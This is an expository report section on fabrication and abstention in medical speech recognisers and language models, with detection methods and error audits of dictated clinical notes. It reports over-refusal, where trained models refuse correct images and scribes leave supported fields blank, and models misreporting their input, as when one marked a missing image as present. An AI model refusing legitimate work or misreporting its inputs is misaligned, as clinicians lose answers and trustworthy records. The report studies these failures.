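Like other omissions, deleted replies are hard to notice on the page. The projection study suggests keeping uncertain segments and flagging them for another transcription or human review. A scribe could, for instance, mark where it discarded audio after a question about chest pain, so the doctor could fill in the patient's answer while she still remembers it.

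## Calibration and abstention

Recognisers and language models assign a probability to every token they output. Software can use these probabilities to flag doubtful passages for a doctor to check, but this works only if invented text gets lower probabilities than accurate text. Often, invented text gets probabilities that are at least as high.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the words to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. To measure this, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, sort a recogniser's tokens into ten bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

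$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of tokens in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of tokens, $\text{conf}$ is the average confidence in the bin and $\text{acc}$ is the share of its tokens that are correct. An invented transcript of 1,000 words might have tokens in only three of the bins.

| Confidence | Words | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
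|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 800 | 96% | 95% | 1 point | 0.008 |
| 70–80% | 160 | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 0.016 |
| 50–60% | 40 | 55% | 35% | 20 points | 0.008 |

The ECE is low, at 0.032, but the top row still contains 40 wrong words. Ten of them could be a sentence that the recogniser invented during a pause. For those ten words alone, the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 96 percentage points. The ECE doesn't show this gap because it uses averages for the whole row, which includes 760 correct words.

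Calibration also differs from discrimination, the ability to rank wrong outputs below right ones. The recogniser in the table gets about 87.8% of its words right. If it gave every word a confidence of 87.8%, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence scores wouldn't help anyone find errors. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fabrication is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen accurate output, which is 50% for random guessing.

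In an experiment by Huo and colleagues, correcting overconfidence made a model's confidence values better calibrated but hardly better at separating wrong tokens from right ones. They added speech-like noise to 400 sentences and transcribed them with a medium-sized Whisper model. When the noise was at least 5 decibels louder than the speech, 11.1% of tokens were wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. The team then trained a small network to spot tokens that were probably overconfident and lower their confidence. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.086 to 0.036, but the equal error rate, at which the share of wrong tokens accepted matches the share of right tokens rejected, only fell from 28.8% to 27.8%.

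Before measuring any of this, the researchers removed obvious fabrications, partly by means of Whisper's own confidence values. Their results therefore mostly describe mishearing.

### Token probabilities and other clues in the transcript

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested the signals on fabrications in real speech. It used Whisper large-v3's transcripts from HALAS, the collection of earnings-call excerpts in which people marked the invented words. About 24% of these transcripts contain a fabrication.

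The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged transcripts that contain a fabrication) with recall (the share of transcripts with fabrications that the detector flags). Some detectors had access to the correct transcript, which a clinic would not have.

| Detector | Needs the correct transcript | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three built-in values | No | 23.6% |
| Language model reading the transcript | No | 32.8% |
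| Features of the text | No | 37.7% |
| Activity inside Whisper's decoder | No | 62.1% |
| Language model comparing two transcripts | Yes | 58.7% |
| Features of the text, compared with the correct transcript | Yes | 62.8% |
| Text comparison plus decoder activity | Yes | 68.3% |

The built-in values are the average token probability, the no-speech probability and the compression ratio. Their F1 score was 23.6%, lower than the score from flagging every transcript. That would have scored about 38% if fabrications were as common in the test set as in the whole collection, or 26% if only 15% of the test transcripts had one, which is roughly the share implied by the published accuracy figures. A badly placed threshold can lower an F1 score, so the values may be slightly more informative than their score indicates. Still, the result fits what Aparin and colleagues saw on recordings without speech,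 where invented text often came with high confidence.

The best single clue in the text was its length relative to the clip's duration, with an AUC of 68%, because a fabrication can contain more characters than anyone could say in that time. Searching for known invented phrases had an AUC of 54%, barely above chance. Those phrases come from non-speech audio and seem to be of little use for finding what Whisper invents in the middle of a conversation.

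Another weakness of token probability in written notes is that it mixes confidence in a fact with confidence in its wording. A model may split the probability between "she takes warfarin" and "she is on warfarin", so each wording can have a low probability even when the two together have a high one.

### Agreement across repeated samples

Sampling methods avoid the wording problem by generating the output several times and comparing meanings. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, *SelfCheckGPT*, in which the model produces a main response with randomness turned off, then several more with it turned on. Software compares each sentence of the main response with the other responses, for instance by checking whether they contradict it.

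Semantic entropy sorts the sampled answers into clusters that mean the same thing, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. It then measures how evenly the probability spreads across the clusters:

$$H = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\ln P(C)$$

If half the samples give a dose of five milligrams and half give nine, the entropy is 0.69. If every sample gives nine, the entropy is zero, even if nobody mentioned that dose.

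When uncertainty is measured by how much repeated answers vary, a fabrication that recurs every time looks certain. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes a pilot study in which a small Llama model answered reading-comprehension questions ten times each. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The invented melanoma diagnoses in Vohra's study would be just as hard to catch, because Claude gave the same diagnosis in 94 of 100 runs for one patient description. Grouping the other six runs together gives an entropy of only 0.23.

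In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a minimal version of the check on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The software kept the first answer if the model judged them consistent and abstained otherwise. The published scores imply the following changes.

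| Model | Correct answers, without → with check | Wrong answers, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it missed about a third of the wrong answers from three of the models and two-thirds of those from Claude. It may have missed some because the model misjudged whether its own answers were consistent. The rest were errors the model made twice. Taking more samples would catch some of these, but would mean running the model more often.

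Published results for these methods vary widely. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a strong detector across tasks, but *BEACON* (2026) reports AUCs of only 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for versions of *SelfCheckGPT* on its own benchmark. A combination of 31 features, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825. A buyer should probably read any single figure as a result for one benchmark only.

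In speech recognition, Koenecke and colleagues relied on the same idea when they compared two Whisper runs, and their method can miss invented phrases that recur in both runs for the same reason.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, because it only takes an extra line in the prompt. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where the possible answers are given. Calibration is worse for free-form answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the stated confidence of some large models did not track their performance. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for calibration matched leading models on it, so calibration seems to depend more on training than on size.

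A model can also misreport its own input, as when Claude marked the missing image as present throughout Vohra's melanoma example. A confidence field that the model fills in the same way deserves similar caution.

### Looking inside the model

Jasiński and colleagues also built a probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Theirs was a small neural network that used the activity of two of Whisper's decoder layers over the whole transcript. It was the best detector that didn't need a correct transcript, with an AUC of 85%. The middle layers held the most information, and averages across the sequence were more useful than peaks at single words. Recall was higher on clips longer than eight seconds.

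On the test excerpts, the probe caught 67% of the transcripts with fabrications, and 58% of its flags were correct. The accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 9% of the transcripts without fabrications. That false-positive rate is tolerable when fabrications are common, but at the 1.4% rate that Koenecke and colleagues found in interviews, about nine in ten of the probe's flags would be wrong.

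Short inventions are the hardest to detect. Jasiński and colleagues compared this probe with the two detectors that used the correct transcript, and found that all three missed the same 12% of the fabrications. Nearly all of these were single function words such as "was" or "the". Most would do no harm in a clinical note, but an invented "no", which is just as short, could.

Probes can also fail on unfamiliar sounds. Aparin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict fabrications over non-speech audio. For Whisper large-v3, training on a wide mix of noises gave an average AUC of 77% to 80% on the full test set. Training on one smaller noise collection gave only 55% to 56% on a different collection of background noise, which is close to guessing. Whisper's own filter supplied the labels and no person checked them, so the probes learned to predict what would get past the filter.

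### Removing the input

If a model gives the same output without the recording or image, the input probably didn't determine that output. Ahmed and colleagues define an evidence advantage that puts this into numbers:

$$\mathcal{A}(v,q,a) = \log p(a \mid q,v) - \log p(a \mid q,\varnothing)$$

The first term is the log-probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ with image $v$, and the second is the log-probability of the same answer with a blank image. Ben-Levi and colleagues label mirages with a cruder version that needs only the two written responses. They require the same answer in both and a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the word counts. If the model answers confidently both times but differently, they label the case ambiguous, because the image may have informed the answer or only led the model to invent something different.

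The same comparison could in principle work on a dictation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser gives "nine" a probability of 80% with the recording and 5% without it. The advantage is 2.8, so the recording clearly mattered. "Evening", at the end of "five milligrams of warfarin every evening", might go from 85% without the recording to 90% with it, an advantage of only 0.06. A detector would flag the word even though the doctor said it. Such false alarms would be common, because predictable words and normal findings are common in medicine.

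On silent recordings, the method could make the opposite error and count invented text as supported by the audio. If training paired silence with "thanks for watching", a silent recording makes that phrase more likely than a blanked-out input does, so the phrase would pass the comparison. The method measures only whether the input influenced the output, and an input can do that without justifying the output.

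### When to abstain

Given a usable confidence value, the remaining question is how low it must be before silence is better than an answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs $k$ points and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of $p - k(1-p)$, so answering is worthwhile only if

$$p - k(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

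With $k = 9$, the threshold is 90%. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of $0.8 - 9 \times 0.2 = -1$, so a model should withhold it.

Different statements in a clinical note need different confidence thresholds. If a wrong warfarin dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good, the software should be 99% sure before writing it. It could record a remark about the weather at 50%, if a wrong remark is only as bad as a right one is good. When a right statement earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $k$, the threshold is $k/(1+k)$. If abstaining loses $c$ points because the doctor has to stop and fill the gap, the threshold falls to $(k-c)/(1+k)$. For $k = 9$ and $c = 1$, it falls from 90% to 80%.

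The rule depends on calibration. At $k = 9$, a model that claims 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will answer, and lose an average of two points per answer. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues told the four models in the table above how a test would score errors and abstentions. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. But at the equivalent of $k = 3$ and $k = 9$, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so never answering would have scored higher.

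### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers have been training models to ignore this rule. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. This makes $k = 0$ and the threshold zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining and the tenth gives partial credit at most. Since developers choose between models partly by such scores, they tend to select the ones that guess.

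In the later paper, the team gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks should penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Under this scoring, the consistency check improved the four models' scores at every penalty they tried, whereas it had lowered all four under ordinary accuracy scoring.

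The 2025 paper also argues that some errors come from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because a model can give each of 365 dates a probability that reflects its uncertainty and still have to output one of them. The bound applies to arbitrary facts about the world and is less relevant to a patient's dose, because the dose is either in the recording or not.

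The argument about incentives carries over better to speech. If a speaker mumbles a word, leaving it out and guessing it wrong each count as one error in the word error rate (WER), while guessing it right adds none, so guessing can only help. If nobody spoke, any word is an error. Let $r$ be the probability that a one-word guess is right and $s$ the probability that nobody spoke. The expected number of errors is $1-r$ for guessing and $1-s$ for leaving the word out, so guessing produces fewer expected errors whenever $r > s$. On a test set trimmed to contain only speech, $s$ is almost zero, and even a wild guess lowers the expected number of errors.

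It is less certain how much of the problem benchmark scoring explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the reward models developers use in later training can score a plausible fabrication above an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale* also treats training on human approval as a separate cause, which changing the benchmarks would not remove. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that fabrication rates have fallen substantially since early models. Accuracy dominated the leaderboards during that time, so developers evidently respond to other incentives too.

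Another objection is that no scoring rule can eliminate fabrication. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the correct answer on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Both can be right, because if every mismatch with the correct answer counts as a hallucination, "I don't know" presumably counts as one too.

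The gap in the evidence seems more serious to a buyer of medical software. The 2026 experiment changed the prompts and the scoring but did not train a model under the new rules, so it shows which answers the rules would favour without showing what training under them would achieve. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a penalty for errors. That matters less for a scribe, since the vendor writes the prompt and could include a penalty.

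### Coverage, risk and guarantees

A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between answering and being right as the confidence threshold moves from lenient to strict, with each threshold giving one point on the curve. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the consistency experiment, Gemini 3 Pro had a coverage of about 99% and a risk of 28% without the check, and a coverage of 70% and a risk of 13% with it. If wrong answers reliably get lower confidence than correct ones, risk drops quickly as coverage shrinks. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, risk stays flat and the system merely answers less often.

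Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate. Suppose a hospital collects 99 passages that its scribe is known to have fabricated, and a detector gives each one a suspicion score. The hospital sets its threshold at the fifth-lowest score and flags everything at or above it. Ignoring ties, a new fabrication's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 gaps around the 99 old scores. Only five of those gaps lie below the threshold, so the chance of missing the new fabrication is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any detector and any language model, even if their confidence isn't calibrated.

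The guarantee does not limit false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it by flagging about 95% of all passages, including accurate ones.

The 5% guarantee also assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same mixture in no particular order. Suppose 80% of the collected fabrications came from quiet rooms, where the detector misses 2%, and 20% from noisy ones, where it misses 17%. The average is 5%, but in an emergency department where every room is noisy, the same threshold misses 17%. The probes that dropped to near chance on unfamiliar noise suggest that such a gap could be large, and Huo and colleagues found that Whisper's calibration broke down once noise became severe. A software update can also break the assumption by changing what the recogniser invents.

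Even if conditions stay the same, the 5% is an average over patients, so most of the missed fabrications could involve a few people with weak or halting voices. A hospital could set separate thresholds for such groups, but it would need enough examples from each.

### Training a model to decline

Filters and thresholds don't make the model itself less likely to fabricate. In October 2026 Ahmed and colleagues presented TIDE, a method that trains vision-language models to decline to answer when the image doesn't support the question. The method is based on their argument that ordinary training never penalises what a model does without a suitable image.

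The first stage trains only the component that passes image information to the language model. That component learns to pick the right image out of five for a given question. In the second stage, the language model receives each of 3,000 questions four times, with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. It is trained to give the usual answer for the correct image and to refuse for the other three.

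Over 15 training runs on ten models, the rate at which the models answered when given unsuitable images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The averages for four runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show what improved and what got worse.

| Input | Measured behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, another field | Answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
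| Wrong image, same field | Answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Refuses | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method almost eliminates the easiest failure but is much less effective against the most dangerous one, in which the model receives another patient's scan of the same kind. Chest X-rays were among the hardest cases. The LLM judge overcounts these failures, so the true rates are probably lower before and after applying the method.

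How much over-refusal matters depends on how often the image is wrong or missing. Suppose ten of every 1,000 requests to a hospital system carry the wrong patient's scan. At the average rates in the table, the training would prevent about one unsupported answer and add about 120 refusals on correct scans. The trade-off is better for black or missing images, but ordinary software can detect those, and compare patient identifiers, before the model runs.

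Refusal thresholds also vary widely between runs of the same model. Two runs of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 6% and 44% of correct images. Ahmed and colleagues could adjust the threshold afterwards by making the first word of a refusal less likely. For one Qwen run, this cut refusals on correct images from 29.2% to 10.0%, while 10.3% of unsuitable images still got an answer. At matched refusal rates, the two runs they compared performed almost equally. Much of the variation between runs may therefore come from the threshold, and little from differences in the ability to tell suitable images from unsuitable ones. A developer could tune the threshold on local data.

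Most of the improvement came from including wrong and missing images in the training data. A model trained instead to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images still answered 77% of the time when the image was unsuitable. Zolkepli's speech recogniser similarly needed examples of both conditions to learn the difference. The learned refusals carried over to MMStar, a separate benchmark, where the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy.

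Training the model was not clearly better than using a separate detector to catch unsuitable images. A detector that measured how well the image matched the question let through 6.0% of unsuitable images and refused 25.8% of correct ones. The trained model also let through 6.0%, but refused 29.2% of correct images. It was more accurate, though, correctly answering 45% of the questions with correct images, compared with 38% when the detector was used. The untrained model, instructed to abstain when necessary, let through 7.0% of unsuitable images and refused 38.0% of correct ones. When asked to classify the image as suitable or not before answering, it let through only 0.8% but refused 71.4% of correct images.

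*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to whispered speech. It describes a recogniser that learns to represent how uncertain the signal is and passes this to the decoder. The model wrote text for 4.5% of noise-only files, compared with 25% to 36% for four other systems. As with any method that reduces invented text during silence, this is an improvement only if the model still transcribes real whispers.

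### Abstention in a clinical note

A chatbot can abstain by saying that it doesn't know, but abstention in a clinical note can take several forms with different meanings. "Not discussed" is a claim about the whole consultation, and it's false if the speech recogniser deleted the patient's reply. "Inaudible" implies that somebody spoke and the software couldn't make out the words. A blank field could mean that the doctor never asked, that the answer was no, or that the software failed.

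The most useful entry records what the evidence establishes. If a patient silently shakes their head when asked about chest pain, for instance, the scribe could write "asked about chest pain, no audible reply". For the telephone consultation with the invented examination, the right entry was "not examined". The clinician had said so aloud, so this entry would not have been an abstention.

A model could also give a partial answer. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) describes training models to answer only as specifically as their knowledge supports. A scribe trained this way might write "started an antibiotic, name unclear" instead of naming a likely drug. According to the paper, such models may give coarser answers or abstain more often on subjects rare in their training data. In a clinic, that could mean vaguer notes for patients with rare diseases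 or unfamiliar medicines.

Where an abstention appears in the record also matters. In Vohra's 2026 test, Claude often wrote in the reasoning field that there was no image but still entered melanoma as the diagnosis. Uncertainty has to be stated in the field it applies to and stay with that field when someone copies it elsewhere.

*HEDGE* (2025) mentions RadFlag, which checks radiology text for fabrication by applying a test of logical support. A fair test of a scribe would use consultations that leave some template fields without evidence, then count both the invented entries and the needless blanks. Suppose a template has 30 fields and the conversation supports 25 of them. A scribe that correctly left the other five blank, but also withheld 15% of the supported entries, would produce about nine blanks per note, nearly half of them needless. A doctor who keeps finding the missing answers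 in the conversation may start filling in blanks from habit, including those the scribe was right to leave.

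## Errors in dictated medical documents before and after review

Medical transcriptionists have long typed a marked blank for the physician to fill in, instead of guessing, when they cannot make out part of a dictation. Zhou and colleagues found that physicians had left such blanks unfilled in 16 of 217 signed notes, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant. Marked blanks are easy to see, so physicians probably also signed notes with errors that were harder to notice.

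The researchers compared every note with its recording at each stage of editing, so they could separate the speech recogniser's mistakes from the work of the people who corrected them, which most audits do not do. The notes date from 2016, so the error rates describe old software.

### Counting errors at three stages

The notes came from 144 physicians at two health systems, Partners HealthCare in Boston and UCHealth in Colorado. They were discharge summaries, office notes and operative notes, averaging about 500 dictated words. Both health systems used back-end dictation with a Nuance speech recogniser.

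A medical or pharmacy student made the reference transcript by replaying each recording at different speeds and checking unclear passages against the patient's records. Annotators then marked the errors in each version, and two practising physicians judged which were clinically significant.

| Version of the note | All errors | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
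|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's output | 8,161 | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the physician's signature | 328 | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

These totals cover all the notes. The paper gives two counts for errors in edited office notes, 239 and 128, and only 128 is consistent with the total of 461.

The true numbers are probably somewhat higher. In the 33 notes that both annotators marked, each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found, although most of the errors that only one found were trivial. The reference also records what the doctor said, which may not be true of the patient. If a surgeon says "left knee" but means the right one, all three versions can contain the mistake and still be scored as error-free.

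### What each review removed

The transcriptionists' editing cut the total number of errors by 94% and the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The physicians' review then cut the remaining total by 29% and the remaining clinically significant errors by 49%. These are net figures, because reviewers can also add errors, as when one transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him".

Two equally good reviewers would produce nearly the same percentages if some errors are easier to catch than others, so the percentages don't show that transcriptionists are much better reviewers than physicians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser makes 1,000 errors, 920 of them obvious and 80 subtle, and that any reviewer catches all the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. The first reviewer removes 944 errors, or 94%. The second sees only the 56 subtle errors that are left and removes about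 17, or 30%.

The transcriptionists had the recording as well as the text, and they returned half of the notes within about an hour. The physicians received only the text. Half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature, and one waited 146 days, by which time the physician is very unlikely to have remembered the wording. Other staff could read the notes in the meantime, so they often used the unsigned versions, which together contained 41 clinically significant errors.

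The reference transcript may also favour the transcriptionists, because the student who made it had their version available. If the student and the transcriptionist misheard the same word, the mistake was treated as correct, and a physician who fixed it got no credit.

A study from Iran suggests that people can remove most errors from their own dictation when they are the first to edit it. In *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes*, Peivandi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2022) had 70 nurses dictate admission notes with two general-purpose Persian speech recognisers and then correct the text. The nurses removed 95% of the errors from one recogniser's text and 97% from the other's, about the same as the transcriptionists in the American study. They may have read more carefully than usual because they were in an experiment, but reviewing first still seems to matter at least as much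 as the reviewer's profession.

The physicians in the American study removed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them, compared with 27% of other errors. They may have concentrated on important passages, or known their patients well enough to notice a wrong drug. Medication errors fell from 15 to 6 during their review, but physical examination errors stayed at 15. Those counts are too small to support much of a conclusion, though they suggest that physicians reread some parts of a note more carefully than others.

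Fewer errors in the raw transcript did not guarantee fewer errors in the signed note. One health system's transcripts had slightly fewer errors per 100 words than the other's (6.6 versus 7.6), a difference that could be due to chance, but its signed notes had three times as many (0.6 versus 0.2).

### Insertions and the errors that survived

Insertions made up 27.0% of the recogniser's errors, or about one for every 50 words dictated. This figure can't be treated as a fabrication rate, because Zhou and colleagues did not record how long the insertions were or whether some sound in the recording had prompted them. About 84% of the recogniser's errors involved general vocabulary, so many of the insertions were probably small words such as "the", perhaps prompted by a breath or a hesitation. Few of these would add a new claim to a note, although the "no" inserted before "distal biliary obstruction"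 did.

The researchers classified some of the errors that most resemble invention as nonsense substitutions rather than insertions. This category covers text so far from the speech that no other category fits, and it includes 574 errors, or 7.0%. The earlier example "neck veins are evaluated" is one of them. Determining how many insertions and nonsense substitutions had no basis in the sound would require listening to the recordings again.

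The physicians' review was best at removing errors that looked wrong. Nonsense substitutions fell by 61%, from 31 to 12, and errors from unclear pronunciation fell by 41%. Deletions fell by only 24% and insertions by 18%. Biro and colleagues suggested that omissions are harder to catch than additions, but here insertions fell slightly less than deletions, possibly because many insertions were too minor for a busy physician to bother correcting.

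One significant deletion survived both reviews. A physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed for pain. The recogniser dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. The sentence still read normally, but the signed note now described a regular dose of the opioid.

### Dictation without a transcriptionist

By 2019 both health systems had moved mainly to front-end dictation, according to the final report on the grant that funded the work, *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents* (Zhou, 2019). Physicians therefore lost the transcriptionist's check.

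The project also had ten physicians write notes on fictional patients, once by dictating and once by typing. The finished dictated notes contained 30 errors and the typed notes 57, a difference that could be due to chance. The recogniser caused 26 of the 30, all in non-medical words such as pronouns, articles and negations. Of the 37 recogniser errors that the physicians corrected, 8 were in medical terms. In interviews, the physicians most often said that the recogniser got proper names and medications wrong, but in the recordings its most frequent errors were in short words. They seem to have watched for mistakes in drug names and overlooked mistakes in short words, which can change the meaning just as much.

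In *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) gave 35 emergency clinicians in Sydney standard tasks in an electronic record, some by voice and some with a keyboard and mouse. Excluding typographical errors, the clinicians made 137 errors by voice and 26 by keyboard. The researchers judged that 43 of the voice errors and 9 of the keyboard errors could have caused major harm. The totals were almost the same as in an earlier run of the experiment (138 and 32), although the team had since tried to fix the connection between the recogniser and the record.

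These clinicians also used their voices to assign patients, find results and place orders, while Zhou's ten physicians only wrote notes, which may explain much of the disagreement. The Sydney team attributed 98 of the voice errors at least partly to the technology, a category that includes software and hardware faults of any kind, so the results are a poor measure of how often the recogniser got a word wrong.

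The Joint Commission (2022), which accredits US hospitals, cites an audit of notes dictated for real emergency department patients that found 1.3 errors per note, 15% of them clinically significant. That is about 0.2 clinically significant errors per note, twice the rate in the signed notes that Zhou and colleagues examined. The two audits also differed in their software, patients and definitions, so the lower rate in the signed notes can't be credited to transcriptionists alone.

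#### Radiology reports

Radiologists adopted speech recognition early, and their departments have published some of the larger audits. In *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software*, Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai had transcriptionists proofread 213,977 Mayo Clinic reports that 147 radiologists had already edited and signed. The reports were a random 5% sample of each radiologist's work between 2011 and 2014. Errors appeared in 9.7% of the reports, and "material" errors in 1.9%.

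That 1.9% leaves out many of the errors that matter most. The transcriptionists called an error material if they could not readily tell what the radiologist had meant. If a recogniser drops the "no" from "no intracranial haemorrhage", the report is clear but means the opposite of what the radiologist said. A proofreader working from the text alone would have no reason to mark it.

du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher (2015), in *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports*, compared two ways of producing reports at a teaching hospital in Cape Town. One observer read 300 reports that radiologists had dictated to a recogniser and edited themselves, and 300 that transcriptionists had typed from recordings. Errors appeared in 77 of the recogniser reports and 28 of the typed ones, and three senior radiologists judged that 29 and 7 of the reports had clinically significant errors. Radiologists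 chose which method to use, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty. The recogniser had also been in use for only six weeks, but inexperience was probably not the main problem, because the share of recogniser reports with errors was still 24.3% four years later.

Zhou and colleagues cite an audit that found a similar gap in breast imaging reports. Major errors appeared in 23% of reports made with speech recognition, compared with 4% of conventionally dictated ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports* says the audit team relayed a suggestion to review reports between six and 24 hours after dictation, because people miss errors when they check their words immediately. A delay may therefore help a physician notice errors in the text, but also make it harder to remember what the report should say.

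Some of these audits count wrong words and others count documents with at least one error, so their figures are easy to misread. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of the field, lists word error rates of 71% for emergency notes and 97% to 98% for nursing notes, but these appear to be the shares of notes containing any error. In Peivandi's study, 97% to 98% of the uncorrected notes had at least one error, even though the recognisers were more than 96% accurate.

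### How far the results apply to newer recognisers

Older recognisers usually had separate components for the two parts of Bayes' rule. One scored how well the sound matched a word's listed pronunciation, and the other scored how likely the word was in that context. Zhou notes that the software could not output a word missing from its dictionary, which helps explain how "lamotrigine therapy" became "layman will try therapy". These recognisers could also turn a cough into "a", but because they had to match each word to a stretch of sound, they were much less able than a generative decoder to write a fluent sentence where the speaker had paused.

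A recent test suggests that invention and mishearing can vary independently. For *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025) read 200 dental records aloud and ran the recordings through ten systems. The table covers five, including two Dragon products from Nuance. Both of Zhou's health systems had adopted one of these, Dragon Medical One, by 2019.

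| System | Median word error rate (WER) | Median error rate on clinical terms | Transcripts with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Professional Anywhere | 33.9% | 48.7% | 0 |
| Dragon Medical One | 24.1% | 29.9% | 0 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 11.0% | 16.1% | 57 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 5.1% | 7.7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe, corrected by GPT-4o | 3.7% | 3.5% | 0 |

Whisper was far more accurate than either Dragon product, but it invented text in more than a quarter of its transcripts. Some of this text was the familiar "thanks for watching", but some was plausible remarks about fillings or missing teeth. GPT-4o Transcribe was more accurate than Whisper and invented text less often. The researchers read from prepared text and didn't adapt any system to the speaker, so the results don't show how the systems would perform in a busy clinic.

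The improvement in accuracy may make the remaining errors harder for a reviewer to catch. O'Kane and colleagues distinguish errors that obviously change the meaning, such as "measly angulated" for "mesially angulated", from errors that change it without looking wrong, such as "upper left canine" for "upper right canine". A language model correcting the transcript can use context to repair the first kind, but the context may not show which canine the dentist meant. The corrected transcripts had the fewest hidden errors of any system, with a clinically significant one in 2% of transcripts from clean audio. But a reviewer who sees mostly polished text has less reason to look for them.

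For this reason, we can't assume that a reviewer would remove 94% of the errors from a current recogniser's output. Many of the errors that transcriptionists removed in 2016 were probably easy to spot, and newer software makes fewer of those. No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed notes from a current dictation system through review to signature, so the removal rate for errors that read fluently is unknown.

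The recording should also help reviewers check text from generative software, and may help even more there. A reviewer listening to the audio will notice an invented sentence because nothing in the recording matches it, while one reading only the text has to remember that nobody said it.

### Transcriptionist editing as a safeguard

The Joint Commission accepts editing by either the physician or a third party, but prefers the third party. The evidence reasonably supports this preference. A transcriptionist is a second reader who can check the note against the recording instead of relying on memory of what it was supposed to say. However, no study here randomly assigned notes to be edited by a transcriptionist or by the physician alone, and none measured whether patients were harmed less. When Zhou and colleagues followed up on the unfilled blanks, they found no sign that the omissions persisted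 in later documents.

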